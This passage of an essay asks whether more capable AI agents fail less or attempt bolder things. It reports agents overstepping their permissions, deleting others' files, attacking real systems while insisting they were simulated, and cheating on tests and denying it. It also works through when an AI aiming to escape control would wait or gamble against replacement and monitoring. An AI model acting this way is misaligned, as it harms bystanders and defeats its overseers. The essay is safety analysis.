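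For nearly all the models in the newer data, the success curve METR fits falls so slowly at long task lengths that a planner scored in proportion to the length of the tasks it completes could always raise its expected score by choosing a longer task. On a typical curve of this kind, with a slope of 0.8 in Zhao's notation, an agent would complete only 0.4% of tasks a thousand times as long as its 50% horizon, but its expected score on such a task would be about eight times that on a task at the horizon. A planner that relied on this curve would therefore choose plans that almost always fail. The curve may be quite wrong at those lengths, because nobody has tested agents on tasks that far beyond their horizons.

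METR's newest measurements, from November 2026, appear in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. Users who started with tasks at the 50% horizon would have to make them ten times as long over the year for the models to keep failing half the time. If they only doubled the length, the failure rate would drop to 13% with a constant error rate, or 23% with Ord's later curve.

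The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Human completion time also doesn't track difficulty for AI evenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less progress than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

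An agent could also fail less by choosing its tasks well. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it could identify the first group in advance and decline all other tasks, it would rarely fail on tasks of this length, instead of failing about half the time.

### The path beside a cliff

Plans can also become bolder all at once. Suppose a robot can take a safe detour or a shorter path along the edge of a cliff. The short path saves 4 points but has 10 risky steps, and the robot loses 100 points if it falls. Its planner uses the robot's true slip rate to choose the route with the lower expected loss.

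If the robot slips on 1% of steps, its chance of falling on the edge is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The expected loss of 9.6 points is more than the 4 points saved, so the planner chooses the detour. The table shows the results for steadier robots.

| Slips per step | Chance of falling on the edge | Route chosen | Actual falls per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Detour | None |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | Detour | None |
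| 0.4% | 3.9% | Edge | 3.9% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | Edge | 2.0% |
| 0.04% | 0.4% | Edge | 0.4% |

As the robot becomes less likely to slip, the number of falls first rises, then drops. The planner switches to the edge route when the robot slips on about 0.41% of steps, where the two routes have the same expected score. Just past that point, the robot goes from never falling to falling on about one trip in 25, yet at a slip rate of 0.4%, taking the edge improves the expected score by only 0.07 points.

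Like the earlier driver in a safer car, a more accurate planner is never worse off by its own score, but that score may leave out harm to others. If a fall also does 100 points of damage to someone below, a robot that slips on 0.4% of steps causes an expected loss of 7.9 points by taking the edge to save 4 points. The planner would still choose the edge because its objective includes only half of that loss.

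In this example, falls cannot exceed 4% of trips, because the planner takes the edge only if the expected loss from falling is less than the 4 points that route saves. Raising the penalty for a fall to 1,000 points cuts the maximum to 0.4%. The robot then stays on the detour until it slips on fewer than about 0.04% of steps.

With more routes to choose from, the failure rate can rise and drop repeatedly as the robot improves. Suppose a narrower ledge saves 8 points instead of 4 but has 40 risky steps. The planner switches from the edge to the ledge once the robot's slip rate drops to about 0.14% of steps, and the chance of a fall jumps from 1.4% to 5.4%. Further improvement lowers that chance again until an even bolder route becomes worthwhile. If no bolder route remains, it keeps declining.

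A similar switch occurs in cliff walking, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. During training, the program sometimes makes random moves to explore. One common learning method accounts for these moves, so the program learns to stay away from the cliff. If the programmer phases out the random moves, the program shifts its path to the edge, because walking there has become safe.

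### Planning up to a risk limit

Designers of many robot planners set a maximum chance of failure instead of penalizing failure, and the algorithm looks for the fastest or most efficient plan within that limit. This is called chance-constrained planning. Lars Blackmore, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams applied it to finding paths around obstacles. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (2023) extends it to robots with many joints. *Probabilistic Guaranteed Path Planning for Safe Urban Air Mobility* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses it to route aircraft over cities, converting the probability limit into a definite region that the aircraft must stay inside.

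Suppose the robot must pass a single wall with at most a 1% chance of hitting it, and its sideways position error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average, so the robot must aim to pass at least 2.33 standard deviations from the wall. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the margin is 2.33 metres.

Better sensors that halve the standard deviation also halve the required margin, to 1.16 metres. If a path closer to the wall is shorter, the planner takes it, so the better sensors shorten the path but leave the chance of a collision at 1%. If the robot had kept its old margin, that chance would have fallen to about 1 in 600,000.

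This resembles Wilde's fixed target level of risk, but a limit is only a ceiling. A planner has no reason to approach the wall unless that improves its score. Suppose the most direct path passes a pillar at a distance of half a metre:

| Standard deviation of position error | Distance from the pillar | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.33 m | 1% |
| 0.5 m | 1.16 m | 1% |
| 0.2 m | 0.5 m (direct path) | 0.6% |
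| 0.1 m | 0.5 m (direct path) | about 1 in 3.5 million |

Once the direct path meets the limit, the planner gains nothing by going closer, and all further accuracy makes the robot safer.

A better search for plans can also make a planner bolder without making its actions any more reliable. Suppose a route passes ten obstacles and the limit on the risk of failure for the whole trip is 1%. A simple planner might allow 0.1% for each obstacle. If nine of them stand in open space and the tenth is at a tight corner, the robot passes the nine with so much room that it uses almost none of their allowance, and its total risk is close to 0.1%. Iterative risk allocation, a method by Ono and Williams, moves unused allowance to where it improves the route most. Here it would move nearly all of it to the tight corner, so the robot could cut that corner more closely and its total risk would rise to nearly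 1%. The new route is better and still within the limit, but the robot would fail almost ten times as often.

Constrained reinforcement learning applies a similar limit to programs that learn by trial and error. The program is trained to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its average number of failures below a set level. In a common version, the training process applies a penalty for each failure, raising it when failures exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. If the program becomes more skilled and fails less, the penalty falls, so riskier behaviour becomes worthwhile again and failures rise back towards the limit. If the penalty reaches zero and failures are still below the limit, nothing pushes them up any further.

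### When accuracy goes into reliability

In the simplest case, a planner has to complete the same task whatever its skill, so it cannot use extra accuracy to attempt a longer one. If its error rate is constant throughout the task and it fails half the time, halving that rate will reduce failures to 29%, and halving it again will reduce them to 16%. The planner could still take shortcuts, as the robot does on the way to a fixed destination, so the designer also has to ask what the planner gains by finishing sooner.

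Greater skill also improves reliability when longer plans add little value. Suppose a plan's value has a ceiling, and a 10-hour plan reaches 63% of it, a 20-hour plan 86% and a 30-hour plan 95%. The planner then chooses as follows.

| Error rate per hour | Best length of plan | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 hours | 50% |
| 5% | 11 hours | 42% |
| 1% | 24 hours | 21% |
| 0.2% | 39 hours | 8% |
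| 0.1% | 46 hours | 5% |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% has an offset of 63%, because longer plans still add a lot of value, while halving it from 0.2% to 0.1% has an offset of only 18%. The planner keeps choosing longer plans, but their length grows much more slowly than its accuracy.

Something similar happens if a planner can divide its work into separate plans. Suppose each plan takes an hour to set up, and the planner chooses the plan length that gets the most work done per hour. Longer plans waste less time on setup but lose more work when they fail. At an error rate of 1% an hour, the best plan takes about 9.5 hours and fails 9% of the time. At 0.5%, it takes about 13.7 hours and fails 7% of the time. The more accurate planner therefore makes longer plans that still fail less often. Not all work can be divided like this, and METR chooses tasks that people cannot easily split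 up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

A large penalty for failure also helps, but its effect depends on how the penalty is set. The earlier planner earns one point per hour of a finished plan, with no ceiling on its earnings. If it loses as many points for a failure as the plan would have earned, it chooses plans that succeed 73% of the time. If it loses ten times as many, it chooses plans that succeed 95% of the time. In both cases, when its error rate halves, it doubles the length of its plans, so its success rate stays the same. The penalty makes the planner more reliable at every level of skill, but the planner still uses all further accuracy to lengthen its plans.

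If the penalty for failure is the same for every plan, reliability can even fall as skill improves, just as safety work lowers survival in Trammell's model when *k* is positive. For example, if the planner loses 10 points for every failure, it does nothing when its error rate is 10% an hour. At 5% it chooses 10-hour plans, which succeed 61% of the time. At 2.5% it chooses 30-hour plans, which succeed only 47% of the time. To keep a fixed penalty working, a designer has to raise it as the planner improves, or limit what the planner can gain from a single plan.

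### When a planner overrates its accuracy

All these planners use their correct error rates. If the robot by the cliff slips on 1% of steps but its planner uses an estimate of 0.4%, the robot takes the route along the edge and falls on 9.6% of trips. With the correct estimate, it would take the detour and never fall.

A strict risk limit gives surprisingly little protection against this mistake. Suppose a planner believes that its position error is half its true size, so that it leaves half the margin it needs:

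| Limit on collisions | Actual chance of a collision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 61 |
| 0.001% | 1.6% | about 1,600 |

Tightening the limit reduces collisions, but by far less than the designer expects. Making the limit a thousand times stricter makes the robot only about seven times safer.

Assuming the wrong shape for the error curve can mislead a planner in the same way. The two curves that Ord compared fit METR's data about equally well, but one gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the other. If a planner with a 1% limit on failure relied on the more optimistic curve and the other was right, it would fail about 6% of the time.

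Benchmarks can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. According to Metavert, METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. An apparent success rate of 50% on such tasks would then be 42% at most. Real work may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long as those measured on work inside OpenAI and Google. If someone used the horizon that was 33 times as long to choose tasks that should succeed 80% of the time, Ord's later curve implies that only about 16% would succeed. Part of the gap may exist because some real tasks are impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

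Even a planner whose estimates are right on average can underestimate the risk of the plan it picks. Suppose every available plan has a 5% chance of failure, and the planner's estimates are typically off by one percentage point in either direction. If it compares 10 plans, there is about a 21% chance that at least one will seem to meet a 3% limit. If it compares 100, the chance is about 90%. The plan it picks still fails 5% of the time. So a planner that compares more plans also needs better estimates, or it will find more plans that only look safe.

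One remedy is to leave extra room for errors in the estimates. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) takes this approach for planners that have only limited data about their surroundings. Another remedy is to run the chosen plans and count the failures. If a planner predicts a 1% chance of collision and the true chance is 12%, 100 trials will produce about 12 collisions instead of one, and the mistake will be obvious. But if it predicts 0.001% and the true chance is 1.6%, there is about a one in five chance that 100 trials will produce no collisions.

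## Are today's more capable AI agents failing less or attempting more?

Designers can work out in advance how a planning algorithm will use a gain in accuracy because they wrote its objective, but nobody can do this for an AI agent built on a large language model. The evidence on agents therefore has to come from how successive models behave and what people ask them to do, and Anthropic is the source of much of it.

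The mountain-guide comparison comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its best-aligned model, meaning the one that most reliably acted as its developer and users intended. The card gives three reasons why greater capability still raised the risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it misunderstands a request or acts on a bad motive, especially if it is as good at breaking into computer systems as Mythos Preview. It often works in ways that ordinary users find harder to follow, so casual checks catch less. And because it usually does well, users have a reason to give it more access and watch it less closely. Only the third is risk compensation. The first two would raise the risk even if users gave the new model the same tasks as the old one.

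On the same tasks, Mythos Preview took destructive actions less often than its predecessors. Anthropic started each model partway through a job that was hard to finish without side effects, under time pressure and with no human to consult. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for example because it gave up at the first difficulty. Both rates were the lowest of any model compared, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The low rate of ineffective responses matters because a model could avoid all destructive actions by refusing to try.

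Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers cut each session off just before the destructive action and had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview choose what to do next. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action less often than Opus 4.6, but how much less depended heavily on which model the sessions came from.

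Tests like these keep the task the same, so they can't show what happens when people give the better model more to do. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely, often with more access and less frequent human contact than they had allowed earlier models, and saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked it to stop a particular evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. The task was easy, and the harm came from a careless choice of method combined with enough access to affect everyone's work.

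A more careful model can do more harm in total if people use it more and give it wider access. Suppose an older model does something destructive in 10 of every 10,000 tasks, users give it 100,000 tasks a year, and each accident takes an hour to repair. That makes 100 accidents and 100 hours of repairs. A newer model does something destructive in only 3 of every 10,000 tasks, but users give it 300,000 tasks a year and wider access, so each accident takes two hours to repair. Accidents fall to 90, but repairs rise to 180 hours. Checking whether this happened with Mythos Preview would require the same totals for it and for Opus 4.6.

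### Bolder models or bolder users?

Incidents can become more serious because the model chooses bolder means, or because people give it harder work and more access. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic mainly blames the work and access, attributing the added risk to the model's greater capabilities and the new uses they made possible. It wrote that every version its staff had used appeared less risky than Opus 4.6 on all assessments that isolated the model's own decisions.

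Some results in the same system card fit this explanation less well. External testers placed models partway through a session in which the model had apparently already begun to undermine AI safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers this a narrow weakness, and the testers never saw Mythos Preview start such sabotage unprompted. In a separate test by Andon Labs, early versions of Mythos Preview told to pursue only a given goal against competitors acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6. In feedback on the final version, staff most often reported that it kept going at obstacles where it should have waited for a person.

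How often a model oversteps can also depend on both its own tendencies and the work its users give it. Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, mostly when it lacked access that a task required or when a fault blocked its way. Harder work probably brings more of these obstacles. If a model improperly pushed past 1% of the obstacles it met, it would overstep on 1% of short tasks with one obstacle and at least once on 18% of long projects with 20. If a new model were half as likely to push past each obstacle, but its users moved from the short tasks to the long projects, the share of jobs on which it overstepped would still rise from 1% to nearly 10%.

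Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It said staff used the model more autonomously than any earlier one. The model was reliable on a set of simpler tasks, and capable but not fully reliable on many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. Users who gave it those longer tasks were therefore accepting some failures so they could attempt more.

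### Less supervision and more success

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users must approve each action by default, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

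Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

The safety people lose by automating approvals depends on how carefully they checked requests before. Users approve 93% of permission requests, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone who was already approving requests without reading them loses almost no protection by automating approval.

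Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which software blocks actions it judges dangerous. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison welcomed it as better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it would not have prevented the damaging action in 11% of cases. If it blocks 89% of damaging actions in ordinary use, someone who had been skipping all approvals could do about nine times as much work with the same number of accidents. Someone who used to read every request carefully might become less safe as soon as they switched.

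The clearest sign that people kept some of the gain as more frequent success comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest category of tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The success rate would have stayed about the same if the staff had used the whole improvement to supervise less or attempt harder tasks, so they apparently used only part of it that way.

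But the staff may not have become bolder. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, even if people watch it just as closely. To measure the offset, we would need to know how often the new model would have succeeded with the old amount of supervision. We also don't know the original success rate, which could have doubled from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. It can't have been above 50%, so staff were already giving Claude Code tasks that it failed at least half the time.

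The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. People who found that automatic approval worked badly may have quit before their 750th session, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody changed their habits. Users may also turn on automatic approval more for convenience than because they feel safe. The study did not measure whether experienced users suffered more damage.

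Anthropic also found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, so growing trust, more ambitious projects or product improvements may have contributed as well as the models' abilities. It fell somewhat after mid-January. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

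Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, users could become less cautious even if the models stopped improving. People already supervised harder work less. Among actions taken through Anthropic's general developer interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. But only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible.

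### Larger projects and riskier guesses

By late 2026 people were giving these models much larger projects. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a scientific model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported in November that the new models had helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. According to the same announcement, the models had also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and spent 30 hours turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. These examples show that people are attempting more. But companies choose successes for launch announcements, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such projects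 fail.

In one exercise, people produced more ambitious work with a more capable model, but graders still didn't consider it practical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from research tasks that participants had 16 hours to complete with Mythos 5.2. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The organisers set the tasks, so the result doesn't show what people would have chosen to attempt.

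A model that is free to stop or decline can also choose how much to attempt. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This is some evidence that the agent is more cautious on harder tasks, though it may not have stopped at the right moments.

Factual questions provide a simpler test, because a model can either answer or say that it doesn't know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 attempted more questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) was slightly lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. If it did as well as before on the other questions,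 it got only about half of the extra ones right. However, training may have made the model more willing to guess without increasing its knowledge, so this may not be a case of risk compensation.

### The 2026 security incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three real organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

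Testers asked the models to attack a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected and able to do real harm. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

In an assessment published in September, Anthropic found that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear signs that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs, the model acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added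 clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because every model faced the same task with the same access, the difference must come from the models themselves. Mythos 5.1 was less willing to take such actions even though it was at least as good at cybersecurity as Mythos 5 across Anthropic's tests.

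That is good evidence against the idea that more capable models must choose bolder methods. It is not conclusive, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave differently in a real environment.

New models have not always been more careful than their predecessors. In June, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour. Those tests did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as the incident. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

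The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The rates from these tests differ enormously:

| Test | Runs with the harmful behaviour |
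|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review, several models | 6 of about 141,000 (0.004%) |
| UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Simulated incident, Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| Simulated incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

The definitions of harm differ too, but the difference in situation probably explains much of the gap. The simulated incident had no permitted solution, so a model could succeed only by overstepping. A model that almost never misbehaves in ordinary tests may misbehave often when it can't otherwise finish. People who keep giving agents harder tasks will put them in that position more often.

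In September Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It gave greater uncertainty after the incidents as the reason. It found that Mythos 5.1 behaved better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, though slightly worse overall than Opus 5. After Mythos 5.2 came out in November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low.

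### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, providing figures from outside Anthropic that allow a comparison between developers. It includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, either by satisfying the scoring system without doing the job properly or by crossing a boundary to get it done. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The early version of Mythos Preview had similarly shut down other people's evaluations.

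The test covers 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so a highly capable model need not cheat often. Capability may even reduce cheating on ordinary tasks, because an agent that can do the job properly has less need of a shortcut. But developers also trained the models differently, so the ranking can't show how much capability itself contributes. And because every model faced the same scenarios, the rates don't show how often each would cheat on the harder work its users might give it.

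Agents often cheat on some harder tasks. The UK AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked the record of every run. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files.

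The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would count as failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, prompts against cheating made four of the models cheat more. How bold an agent's methods are therefore depends on both the user's instructions and the model.

Cheating also makes it harder to tell whether agents are failing less. If a weaker agent gives up on a hard task and a stronger one fakes success, the recorded failure rate falls even though neither completed the task. When Kouremetis tested models without telling them not to cheat, they appeared to pass 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Counting only honest solutions raises the failure rate from 58.5% to 73.9%.

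## Would a superintelligent planner's bolder plans still fail?

A superintelligent system would far surpass people in every ability, including scientific, economic and military ones. One reason for optimism is that it might still fail often because it would attempt harder things. The argument has four steps:

1. A planner weighs what a plan would gain against the risk that it fails.
2. Greater skill lowers that risk, so bolder plans become worth trying.
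3. Bolder plans bring new kinds of error, which the planner's skill does not yet cover.
4. So even a superintelligent planner would often fail at its most ambitious aims.

The first two steps describe the robot beside the cliff well. But that robot eventually ran out of bolder routes and then fell less often. The fourth step holds only if there is always a bolder plan worth trying and each one is hard enough to bring failures back to their old level.

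### Can a capable system take power?

Some authors think the world limits what intelligence can achieve, which would support the third step. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power. A system can be very good at tasks without having much power over the world. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

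A podcast summary from the Carnegie Endowment gives some of Kapoor's reasons. Electricity and the internet changed society gradually because businesses and other institutions had to change too, and Kapoor expects the same of AI. Kapoor also argues that even a capable system would have power only if people and institutions chose to give it some. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticise writers who expect highly advanced AI to dissolve human institutions.

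Suppose a plan needs the cooperation of six organisations, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all six agree is only 26%, even if the planner does its own part perfectly. A more skilled planner could improve those odds only by being more persuasive or by bypassing some of the organisations.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that human abilities are not a ceiling for AI, and they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. No planner could practise taking over a country that many times, and the country's institutions would change their behaviour after the first attempt.

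*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes a different part of the essay. It argues that even if AI arrives gradually, that would not show it resembles earlier technologies, and that it is a serious mistake to think people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

Much of this dispute is about whether a system can take power that nobody gave it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe cases of AI agents taking access that nobody meant them to have. Hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Agents also used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. These cases count against the view that a system gets access only if institutions choose to give it. But taking access is much easier than keeping it once people have noticed, and the agents did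 not show that they could keep it.

### Planners with a fixed aim

Risk compensation can occur only if a planner can choose how much to attempt. A planner with one fixed aim can put all its extra skill into reliability, for example by preparing fallbacks for the steps most likely to go wrong.

An aim can be both fixed and extremely ambitious. Taking control from humanity may be an example, since a planner that succeeded would have little control left to gain on Earth. Once the plan is feasible, further skill would mostly make it more likely to succeed. The planner might go on to more ambitious projects and fail at some of them, but those failures would come too late to help the people it had overpowered.

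Even a flawless planner with a fixed aim can fail if the outcome depends on luck. The fourth step is most convincing for planners whose goal has no upper limit.

### Waiting or gambling

A planner may also be able to choose when to act. Suppose a system has the goal of escaping human control and would lose everything if it tried and failed. Its chance of success is 10% now and rises by 10 percentage points a year as it gains skill and access. But each year its developer may replace it, which would end its plans.

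If *p* is its present chance of success and *q* is the yearly chance of replacement, the system does better to wait another year as long as:

(1 − *q*) × (*p* + 0.1) > *p*

The table shows when it would act.

| Chance of replacement each year | Chance of success when it acts | Attempts that fail | Chance that it ever succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | None | 63% |
| 15% | 60% | 40% | 27% |
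| 30% | 30% | 70% | 15% |
| 60% | 10% (acts at once) | 90% | 10% |

A system with a 5% chance of replacement behaves well for nine years and then acts when it can't fail, but one with a 60% chance gambles while it is still unskilled. The optimistic argument fits the impatient system much better than the patient one. The attempts people saw would also mislead them, because impatient systems would make most of the early ones.

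Replacing AI systems frequently makes failed attempts more common, but it gives each system less chance of ever succeeding. This helps only if people respond to the failures. If six systems in a row each made the same gamble with a 10% chance of success, there would be a 47% chance that at least one succeeded.

A system that gets something it values from cooperating has more reason to hold back, like the developer with a positive *k* in Trammell's model. A system about to be replaced loses that reason, but it might still not gamble if it expected its successor to share its aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers ways a model could help later misaligned models, such as hiding backdoors in code or tampering with training data. A system that could do this might prefer a small, quiet action to a bold one.

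Rivals have much the same effect as a higher chance of replacement. Suppose the system in the first row also faces a rival that has a 25% chance each year of acting first and taking everything. The system would then act when its chance of success reached 30%, instead of waiting until it was certain. But AI systems need not treat one another as rivals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of OpenAI agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

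Competition between companies could improve a system's chance of success at any level of skill. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. A company that spends less on monitoring is less likely to catch a system that acts against it.

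The incidents that companies have disclosed show little sign of patient planning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt by its models to hide what they did. This is only weak evidence about more capable systems, because a patient system would not have caused an incident yet.

### Would repeated failure be reassuring?

Failed attempts protect people only if someone notices them and stops the system. Suppose people have some chance of catching a system after each failure, and it keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught. The table shows how likely it is to succeed first.

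| Chance of success per attempt | Succeeds first if people catch 30% of failures | Succeeds first if people catch 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 10% | 27% | 11% |
| 50% | 77% | 53% |

A system that fails nine times out of ten still has a better than one in four chance of eventually succeeding if people miss most of its failures, because it can try again. Even excellent monitoring protects much less against a more skilled system, because that system needs fewer attempts.

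In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk, partly because a misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once. Anthropic expects that some attempts would happen where it was monitoring, and that staff would then notice at least one and fix the problem. This argument works better for reversible harm, and the report assesses irreversible threats separately.

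Developers have sometimes taken a long time to notice failures. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological risks.

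People also have to learn from the failures they notice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on poor operational security as well as on the models' recklessness and convenient reasoning. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so knowing about them was not enough to prevent the incidents. The more serious failures did have some effect. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

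A failed plan can harm people who had no part in it, such as someone standing below the robot's cliff. In the UK AISI's test, Anthropic explains, Mythos 5 only had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, yet its actions affected real people and organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention OpenAI agents that attacked a public software repository and tried to upload malicious software. Outsiders may have to spend hours on checks and repairs after such an attempt, even if it fails. So a planner that usually fails can still do a lot of damage, especially if it makes many attempts.

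### The doomed climber

Even if powerful systems do keep failing, their later failures may be worse than their earlier ones. That is the worry behind the climber who uses chalk to get higher and then falls further. Cappelen and colleagues turn the example into an argument against AI safety work, with four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** AI will have a safety failure at some point.
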